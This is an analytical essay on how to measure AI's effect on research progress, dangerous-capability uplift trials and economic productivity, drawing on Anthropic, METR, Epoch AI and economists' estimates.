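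Anthropic says it relied most on its staff's daily experience, in which the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. This experience is better evidence about replacement than about acceleration, because a tool can speed up people it can't replace.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputed the productivity argument in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He pointed out that "4 times as productive" can mean several things:

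- Serial labor acceleration. How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to do as well as it does now?
- Parallel labor acceleration. How many times more staff of the same kind would it need, without AI?
- Current work acceleration. How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
- Fraction of work done by AI. What share of the code, for example, did AI write?

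AI can speed up a person's current work by much more than it raises the value of what they produce. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on core experiments, which AI doesn't speed up, and 20 hours using AI to build dashboards that would have taken 140 hours by hand. Her current work acceleration is 160/40, or 4. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboards and spent all 40 hours on experiments. If the dashboards are worth as much to her as 25 hours of experiments, AI has raised the value of her week from 40 to 45 hours of experiments, a factor of about 1.1.

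Greenblatt's formula for progress uses serial labor acceleration:

research speed = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labor speed and computing power doubles research speed. The last third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With a labor speed-up of 4 and no extra computing power, research is 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast, and overall progress is about 1.76 times as fast (Greenblatt rounds this to 1.75).

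He is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. The table shows how much that matters.

| Labor speed-up | Progress with exponent 0.3 | Progress with exponent 0.55 | Progress with exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 8 | 1.58 | 2.43 | 3.19 |
| Needed to double progress | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

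A true fourfold labor speed-up could therefore fall well short of Anthropic's threshold or cross it, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured well. Anthropic's 40-fold requirement would imply an exponent of about 0.25 in this formula, which is below Greenblatt's range. He suspects that Anthropic either has an unpublished model that differs from the public ones or doesn't take its survey figure literally.

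Greenblatt didn't believe the fourfold figure either. He guessed that labor was sped up about 1.55 times in April, which would make progress only 1.18 times as fast. By his estimates, Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of progress, but the main reason was that staff had overestimated their productivity.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more detail on the poll behind the fourfold figure. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. That wording should exclude the dashboards in the example above. But Anthropic thinks many respondents may not have considered such subtleties, and expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

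In a smaller survey of 18 people, one respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Even if Anthropic had chosen the respondents at random, one in 18 would be compatible with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of staff thinking the model could already replace such an employee.

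METR criticized an earlier internal survey by Anthropic in its May 2026 review of the company's February Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. It considered the results weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

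Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, more than a third of them academics or PhD students, and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. If the gap is similar at Anthropic, a fourfold gain in speed might mean a roughly two- to threefold gain in value. Value is closer than speed to what Greenblatt's formula requires.

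Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about METR's developer trial, in which people overestimated the effect of AI on their speed. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

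METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of their colleagues' work. A manager can compare what teams deliver, but she would have to remember how many people and how much computing power each team had gained.

### Nearly twice as fast

By August 2026, Anthropic was crediting AI with a much larger speed-up. In its Risk Report that month, it wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

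This is hard to reconcile with the April argument. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, a speed-up just below 2 should take nearly as much, and no published survey has reported a gain close to that size. The two documents may measure different things, such as the speed of research and the speed of overall progress. Otherwise, Anthropic probably changed its mind about how productivity turns into progress.

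The threshold had changed too. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy in force since July sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Because the attribution need only be plausible, a company can meet the second condition without establishing how much AI contributed.

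METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks the company had already met it.

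METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period that began in March 2024, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

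On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast. That is less than the doubling due to AI that the April card seemed to require. The July wording might require only an overall pace close to 2 and a plausible link to AI, so the same evidence could satisfy it.

The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The estimate also depends heavily on the newest models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a recent system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models had put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding unreleased models raised it to 1.9. It also reports that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

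Several people proposed other explanations for the bend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well. Under that explanation, the lasting acceleration was real but smaller.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the blogger of that name, points out that the slope for OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 might have come from the same change in training methods, made later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends this some support by finding that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

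Later models should help test this. A new training method would make the line steeper once, and it would then stay straight, whereas a strong feedback loop from AI should keep making it steeper. There are too few data points to tell yet. METR had internal evidence that might settle the question, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%.

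METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but labs also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has good reason to give them proportionally more computing power. Labor would then account for 55% of the combined growth on a log scale in Greenblatt's formula. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half.

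But if Anthropic added the computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, the computing power is a mediator, and its effect counts as part of AI's effect. If Anthropic would have bought the same chips anyway, the computing power is a confounder. Both are probably partly true. The distinction also matters for the feedback loop, since each further round would need more chips and money as well as a better model.

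### Lines of code and the share of research

By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae reported in October that, according to a securities filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level.

Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose as Anthropic's coding agents improved, so AI surely caused most of the increase in code. It is much less clear how much of the code was useful. Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also describes projects that would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so four years of labor is a poor estimate of their value.

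Other factors could also affect the count. Better testing systems let engineers merge more changes, and automatic review lets them merge sooner. A company can also reorganize its codebase, generate more test code or change whom it counts as an engineer. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, as Chen and Stratton found at other firms.

The jump between the two quarters is a reason to doubt that code per engineer measures labor. If it did, Greenblatt's formula would convert an 8-fold increase into progress 2.4 times as fast, and a 45-fold increase into progress 5.7 times as fast (although he doesn't trust the formula beyond about 30). METR's estimate for October was around 2. Code takes time to improve models, so the gap may narrow, but code per engineer is probably now much less closely related to research.

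In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. If Claude had taken over 26% of the existing work and needed no human time, the staff would have only the remaining 74% to do and could finish the whole job 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

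The share can also rise without freeing anyone's time. Suppose people lead 100 projects and Claude starts 35 minor ones that would not otherwise exist. Claude then leads 35 of 135 projects, again 26%, while the original 100 proceed at the same speed. A company can also raise the share by giving Claude permission to lead more work. Anthropic's models also rated the projects, so a newer rater or different instructions could change the result. An outside panel that rated a sample of the same projects from both months would help rule this out.

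### Long days in OpenAI's Codex repository

The code for OpenAI's programming tool Codex is public, so outsiders can inspect some of the company's work. Epoch AI analyzed 41 core contributors to Codex and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each batch of changes. It then added up the estimates for each contributor's working day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these days, up from 2% a year earlier.

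A day estimated to contain 24 hours' work may not show that AI helped, even though nobody could do that much by hand in a normal working day. Epoch AI assigned work to days by the dates on which contributors recorded changes, so an engineer who works on something for four days and records it all on Friday will seem to have done it all on Friday. The three models' estimates also differed, with the highest typically 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were double the true figures, a 24-hour day would really contain 12 hours of work, which is long but possible.

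The starting figure is also weak because it comes from only 101 contributor-days just after the repository opened, so 2% means two days. The share of contributor-days with at least 12 hours' work fell from 15% to 7% in the following quarter, then rose to 25% by the second quarter of 2026. The later rise is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the team, its working hours or the type of work may have changed as the product grew.

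Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The figures also cover one software product and are little evidence of how quickly OpenAI trains better models.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Measuring the models themselves avoids some of these problems. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

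In November 2026, OpenAI published this measure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, using a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous four years.

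AI may have contributed, for instance by finding better model designs or cleaning the training data. Larger training runs may also have contributed, and a higher proportion of code in the training data would probably help on this test in particular. If the test set includes AI-written code, newer models may also predict it better because they have trained on more such code.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a specific explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated human research and then used spare computing power to scale up quickly.

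This account would also make the 7.1 figure misleading, because the slope before 2026 would reflect a stall. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, less than a third of the recent rate. If OpenAI has been catching up, the rate should fall once it has used up the accumulated research and computing power, whereas the rate could stay high or rise if AI is driving the change.

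Loss also covers only part of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could speed up greatly at that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

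According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. The sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. METR hypothesizes that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

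If OpenAI published the computing power and amount of data used for each of the 13 models, researchers could estimate how much of the fall came from scale. The rest would still combine the effects of human and AI research. Separating those would require records of which improvements OpenAI made, when work on each began and how much of that work AI did.

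## Tests of uplift and dangerous capability

AI developers also need to know whether a new model would help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon. The most direct test is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to do a task with the model or with ordinary resources such as internet search. They treat the difference in results as the risk the model adds. The task is usually a safer stand-in for the dangerous one.

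### What the AI group gets besides the model

The AI group's results depend on the participants' skill in using AI as well as on the model, and training can raise that skill. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift trials. One expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. The deadline and the pay also matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance.

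Most trials test people who work alone and have no expert to ask. Yet one of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for "individuals or groups", and a more serious one concerns well-resourced teams. Some trials do test teams, including a 2024 trial of 15 teams listed in a table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). It found no significant uplift, but a trial of that size could detect only a very large effect.

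Testers also give the model a scaffold, and they often remove the model's safeguards to see what someone who got around them could do.

### Who gets the coaching

These extras can bias an uplift trial in either direction. Suppose the share of people who complete a task depends on whether they have AI and whether an expert has coached them in the subject, as in the invented numbers below.

| | No coaching | Coaching |
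|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 30% |
| AI | 25% | 45% |

If researchers coach only the AI group, they will measure an uplift of 25 percentage points and credit all of it to the model, although coaching alone would have produced 10. If they coach everyone, they will measure 15, and if they coach nobody, 5. Each comparison is accurate for its own conditions, so readers can't interpret a headline figure unless the report also describes the coaching.

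*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers not to bundle AI with extra training or a better interface. The control group should, for example, get the same screen layout with the AI features turned off. This keeps the effects of training or interface changes out of the measured effect of the AI.

A trial can also understate uplift if it tests people without training them. A trial that coaches nobody might find an uplift of 5 percentage points, which may reassure people, while an attacker who took a course first would get 15 from the same model. A group with a month to prepare could also divide up the work, build its own tools and learn which of the model's answers to distrust. If such a group succeeded 70% of the time with AI and 40% without it, the uplift would be 30 points. A test of untrained individuals following a fixed procedure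 would miss the gains from this preparation.

Training in how to use AI is almost useless to people who have no AI. Giving it to both groups is still sensible, because it keeps them equally motivated and equally familiar with the study. But the trial then measures the effect of AI on people with that much training, and can't measure how much the training contributed.

### Novices in a laboratory

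The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters.

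Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models before the random assignment, so training can't explain a difference between the groups. Nobody received training in the laboratory techniques. Participants switched freely among the three companies' models, and two new models became available before the trial ended, one of them only four days before. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to a changing set of models and did not compare one model with another.

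Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. By their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

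Four hours of training may have been too little. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Heavier users were not clearly more successful on the one task where Hong and colleagues checked. But struggling participants may have asked for more help, so this doesn't show that more skillful use wouldn't have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with better tools and interfaces.

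Computer-based trials have found larger effects. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet in a study of eight sets of biology tasks. This is probably partly because AI helps more with knowledge than with hands-on work, but the two studies also gave people different amounts of practice. In the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants worked through several sets of tasks over two months, while the other 47 typically did one task each.

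Ratios are also hard to compare when baseline success rates differ. In one of the laboratory tasks, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so even a perfect AI could not have made success more than 1.8 times as likely.

### Biologists with three generations of Claude

Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview took place entirely on paper. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

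Anthropic reports that the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the Mythos Preview average was well above the 1.8 failures that Anthropic had set as a sign of notable capability.

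Anthropic does not mention any training in how to use the models. It does compare several models on one task, which most trials don't, but under slightly different conditions. The people using Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had to fit their 16 hours into three days. In an earlier trial, ten people using the still older Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The extra day may have helped, the participants may have been better, or the difference may be chance. The gap of 2.3 failures between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is more informative because both groups had the same deadline, but it is still uncertain because the groups were so small.

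Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent with extra tools and no biologist. Those runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used the model. Perhaps the biologists didn't know how to get the most out of it, or perhaps the extra tools made up for the lack of an expert. A well-organized group would use both experts and the extra tools, but the trial didn't test that combination.

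A smaller trial shows why a comparison of models also needs a group without AI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 novices who did a planning task with either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant was a marked outlier. The report concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The comparison can't establish this, because two models that both helped a great deal would also show little difference. Poor plans in both groups would be better evidence, although 20 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

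### Changing the scaffold

The same problem arises in tests that involve no people. In one of the tasks Anthropic used to check for automated research, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Claude Opus 4.6 sped it up 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one.

Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. The model's result depended on its scaffold, the software around it. With the standard scaffold, it fell short of the eight-hour mark, scoring below its predecessor Opus 4.5 (252-fold) and far below Mythos Preview (399-fold). With the experimental scaffold, the same model passed the 40-hour mark and scored higher than both.

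Changing the scaffold raised the best score by a factor of 2.2, about as much as replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview did. Both comparisons use the best result from each setup, so luck and the number of attempts affect them. Anthropic gives no result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that model would have gained as much.

### Holding the coding agent fixed

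One solution is to vary a single component and keep the others the same. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments in AI research. In an ordinary test, a model that chooses badly but programs well can look like a good researcher. So in *TasteVal*, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code.

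The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent as the models, with the same computing budget. The agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A difference in programming ability can't explain this result, because the experts and the model used the same agent. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task barely changes the estimate.

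The split might have handicapped models by hiding the code from them. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split. This suggests the split didn't handicap Opus 4.8, but the interval for the ratio between the two scores is wide, from 0.69 to 1.67.

A fixed procedure makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't show the most a model can do. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to optimize the scaffold. When they made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, although the interval for the efficiency gain includes zero. The figure of 2.3 also depends on the choice of coding agent. Opus 5.5 comes from the same developer as that agent and may be able to instruct it more easily than other models can, so the test is worth repeating with another company's agent.

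### A better trial

An uplift trial could use TasteVal's fixed procedure but vary the training people receive. Researchers would randomly assign people to no AI, an older model or a newer one, and separately to training or no training. The next table adds a newer model to the invented example.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 30% |
| Older model | 25% | 45% |
| Newer model | 42% | 48% |

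A trial of trained people would find that the newer model adds only 3 points over the older one, while a trial of untrained people would find that it adds 17. The full table shows that the newer model does nearly as much for beginners as the older one did for trained people. That would matter a great deal for safety, because far more people could then do the task.

Including a series of older models in the trial also helps researchers account for changes outside the models. If researchers test one model this year and another next year, the second group may do better because people have become more used to AI. Including last year's model in both trials shows how much of the improvement came from the users. This method requires the developer to keep old versions available and unchanged, which doesn't always happen. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing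 many more requests while his team was still planning its experiment.

Researchers should also log which model each person used, how often and for what. Otherwise they can't tell whether a model didn't help or people didn't use it, or notice that someone in the control group used AI at home. Their main comparison should still be between the groups as assigned, since the people who choose to use a model most may differ from the rest.

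Results from the best-organized condition belong in a separate part of the report. A few teams would get several weeks, a specialist in using AI and permission to build their own scaffold. There would be too few teams for a precise estimate, but researchers could watch how they adapt. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim for this kind of rich description and give up on statistical power. That is reasonable for a handful of teams but goes too far as a general rule, because a description of people succeeding with AI doesn't show how they would have done without it.

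### What it would cost

Active Site's trial took about 24,000 hours of participants' scheduled time (153 people, 39 sessions, four hours each). Since detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people, a crossed version could need over 600 people and 95,000 hours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05, which would add about 70% to both figures.

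A developer can't run a full crossed trial for every release. It could run the trial on computer-based tasks, which are cheaper, and test only a few conditions in the laboratory. It could also measure partial progress, which is more informative than completion when very few participants finish. For ethical reasons, the tasks have to be stand-ins, because training organized teams in dangerous work would itself create a risk.

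In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This leaves more money for testing the models that matter most. But an unchanged model can become more dangerous after release as people learn to use it and build better scaffolds. Opus 4.6's two kernel scores show how large such a gain can be.

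### The model alone or the worst realistic package

Some would argue that a safety test shouldn't try to isolate the model's effect, because an attacker won't stop at four hours of training and a standard scaffold. On this view, a developer deciding whether to release a model should test the worst realistic case, which is the most capable group that might plausibly want to do harm, using the best tools it could build.

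The argument is right about what the AI group should get, but the test still needs a comparison group. An organized team that succeeds with the new model might also have succeeded with last year's model or with none, and testers can always add experts until the AI is unnecessary. Giving the comparison group the same package without the new model shows how much the release would change.

The users who are most dangerous with a model are not always the ones who gain the most from it. If AI partly replaces expertise, as it perhaps replaced a colleague at Procter & Gamble, a lone novice would gain more from the model than a skilled team, but the team would still be more dangerous overall. Several experts who probed Mythos Preview for Anthropic found it most helpful where they knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field.

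Testing the model under a simple fixed procedure is still useful because it is cheaper and a developer can repeat it for each version to see whether the new one is more capable. If untrained individuals succeed with a model, organized groups very probably can too, so the test can reveal a danger. But failure by untrained individuals is little evidence about what organized groups could do.

Anthropic's more serious threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns what a team and a model can do together. In the July 2026 wording, a model crosses it if a well-resourced team using the model could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A direct test would give some teams the model, some a specialist and some neither, and have them all attempt a safe stand-in task. Anthropic instead concluded that Opus 5 was below the threshold largely because the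 evidence suggested that it was weaker in this area than Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. That conclusion therefore depends on the accuracy of the earlier judgment about Mythos 5.

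## Forecasts of AI capability and impact

Forecasters project a gain measured in one place to a later date or to other organizations. If AI and organizational change produced the gain together but the forecaster credits AI alone, the forecast will probably be wrong, either too high or too low.

### How the projections go wrong

Suppose a firm adopts AI and reorganizes in the same year, and its output rises by 60%. A forecaster who attributes the whole rise to one generation of AI will expect the next model to add another 60%, bringing output to 2.56 times its original level. But the firm can make a given reform only once, and the next model adds 12%, so output reaches 1.79 times the original. The error compounds with each new model. After two more that add 12% each, output would be 2.25 times the original, while the forecast would be 6.55 times.

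The extrapolation could still prove correct if the firm found an equally valuable reform for every new model. To judge how likely that is, a forecaster would need to know how often the firm has reorganized successfully before, and would get little help from the models' test scores.

A forecaster can also mistake a small gain in an organization that hasn't changed how it works for a sign that the AI is weak. In the earlier hospital example, AI added only 10 scans a day under the old procedure. A forecaster who saw only that figure would predict too little from AI, and would be surprised when the hospital set up a sorting desk and output rose from 110 to 160 scans a day with the same model. A forecaster who didn't know about the sorting desk may then overestimate AI by crediting the increase to whichever model came out that month.

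Another mistake is to apply a result from one well-prepared organization to others that lack its data and staff. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Most have not adopted it at scale, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to figure out how to use it. If a tenth of firms gained 60% and the rest gained 10%, the average gain would be 15%, a quarter of what a case study of a successful firm would suggest.

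Forecasts based on early results are usually too high, because those results tend to come from firms that were prepared for AI. Cho and colleagues cite evidence from several countries that AI adoption is concentrated among large firms that were already productive. But a forecast will be too low if AI makes up for something those firms already had and others lack. In Cho and colleagues' model, skilled people gain less from AI than beginners on tasks it does reliably, and more on tasks where it makes mistakes that a skilled person would catch. A trial of experts doing routine work could therefore understate how much beginners would gain.

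### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast of AI's economic impact. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that when some tasks become cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of GDP times their average cost saving.

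gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of those worth automating × labor cost saving × labor's share of costs

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different inputs in the same formula that year and got a gain about ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
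|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two results. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals who used ChatGPT for short writing tasks took 40% less time, and an early estimate for the customer-support agents described above was 14%. The writers worked alone on a one-off assignment, and the support firm changed little besides adding the tool, so both figures are close to AI-only effects. A forecast based on them assumes that firms will keep working much as they do now.

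This assumption about cost savings explains only a small part of the gap between the two forecasts. Even if AI removed the whole labor cost of the tasks Acemoglu counts, his formula would give only 2.5%. Most of the tenfold difference comes from the estimates of how many tasks AI affects and how many are worth automating. Reform could matter a great deal here, since a firm that has connected its data and simplified its procedures will probably find more tasks worth automating. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of where computer vision would pay for itself, so it doesn't measure what language models could do in a reorganized firm.

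Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high. The early trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success. Many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no such measure, so he lowered his estimate to about 0.53%.

Acemoglu's critics mostly object to what his formula leaves out. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Contra Acemoglu on AI* that the headline figure ignores new kinds of tasks and gains in the productivity of capital. Acemoglu acknowledges in his paper that new tasks could matter more than savings on existing ones, but he doesn't include them. His earlier book with Simon Johnson, which Gans discusses in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, describes how factory electrification created new work for engineers and others who redesigned production.

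The slow spread of electricity partly supports Acemoglu, because a reform that takes thirty years will contribute little within ten. His estimate is a reasonable forecast of what AI would add if firms changed little and AI stayed near the level of the early trials. His claim that AI will add "no more than" this amount is harder to defend, because it rules out gains that his formula cannot count.

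### Estimates from usage data

In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) estimated from a million conversations with Claude that widespread AI adoption would add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labor productivity growth over the next decade. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person with and without AI. By these estimates, tasks requiring a high-school education went 9 times as fast with AI on average, and those requiring a college degree went 12 times as fast.

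Labor productivity and total factor productivity are different measures. If investment keeps pace and labor earns 60% of income, a 1.8-point annual gain in labor productivity growth corresponds to a gain of about 1.1 points in total factor productivity growth, which is about 16 times Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year.

Anthropic then discounted each time saving by how often Claude succeeded, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points based on conversations and 1.0 based on businesses calling the model from their own software. It also adjusted for tasks that hold up the rest of a job. A teacher's classroom hours, for example, don't shrink when she prepares lessons faster. This second adjustment alone lowers the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 if tasks are complements to a degree that economists often assume. With both adjustments, the estimate is 0.8 for conversations and 0.6 for business use, still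 about five to seven times Acemoglu's.

If people can instead shift their time toward the tasks that AI speeds up most, the estimate rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points, before any discount for failures. Anthropic treats this as a question of how easily one task substitutes for another, but the answer depends partly on how a firm divides its work. For example, a school can't have one teacher prepare lessons for everyone unless it changes its teachers' jobs. Some of the range from 0.6 to 2.6 points therefore reflects uncertainty about organizational change, although the calculation doesn't include it as a separate input.

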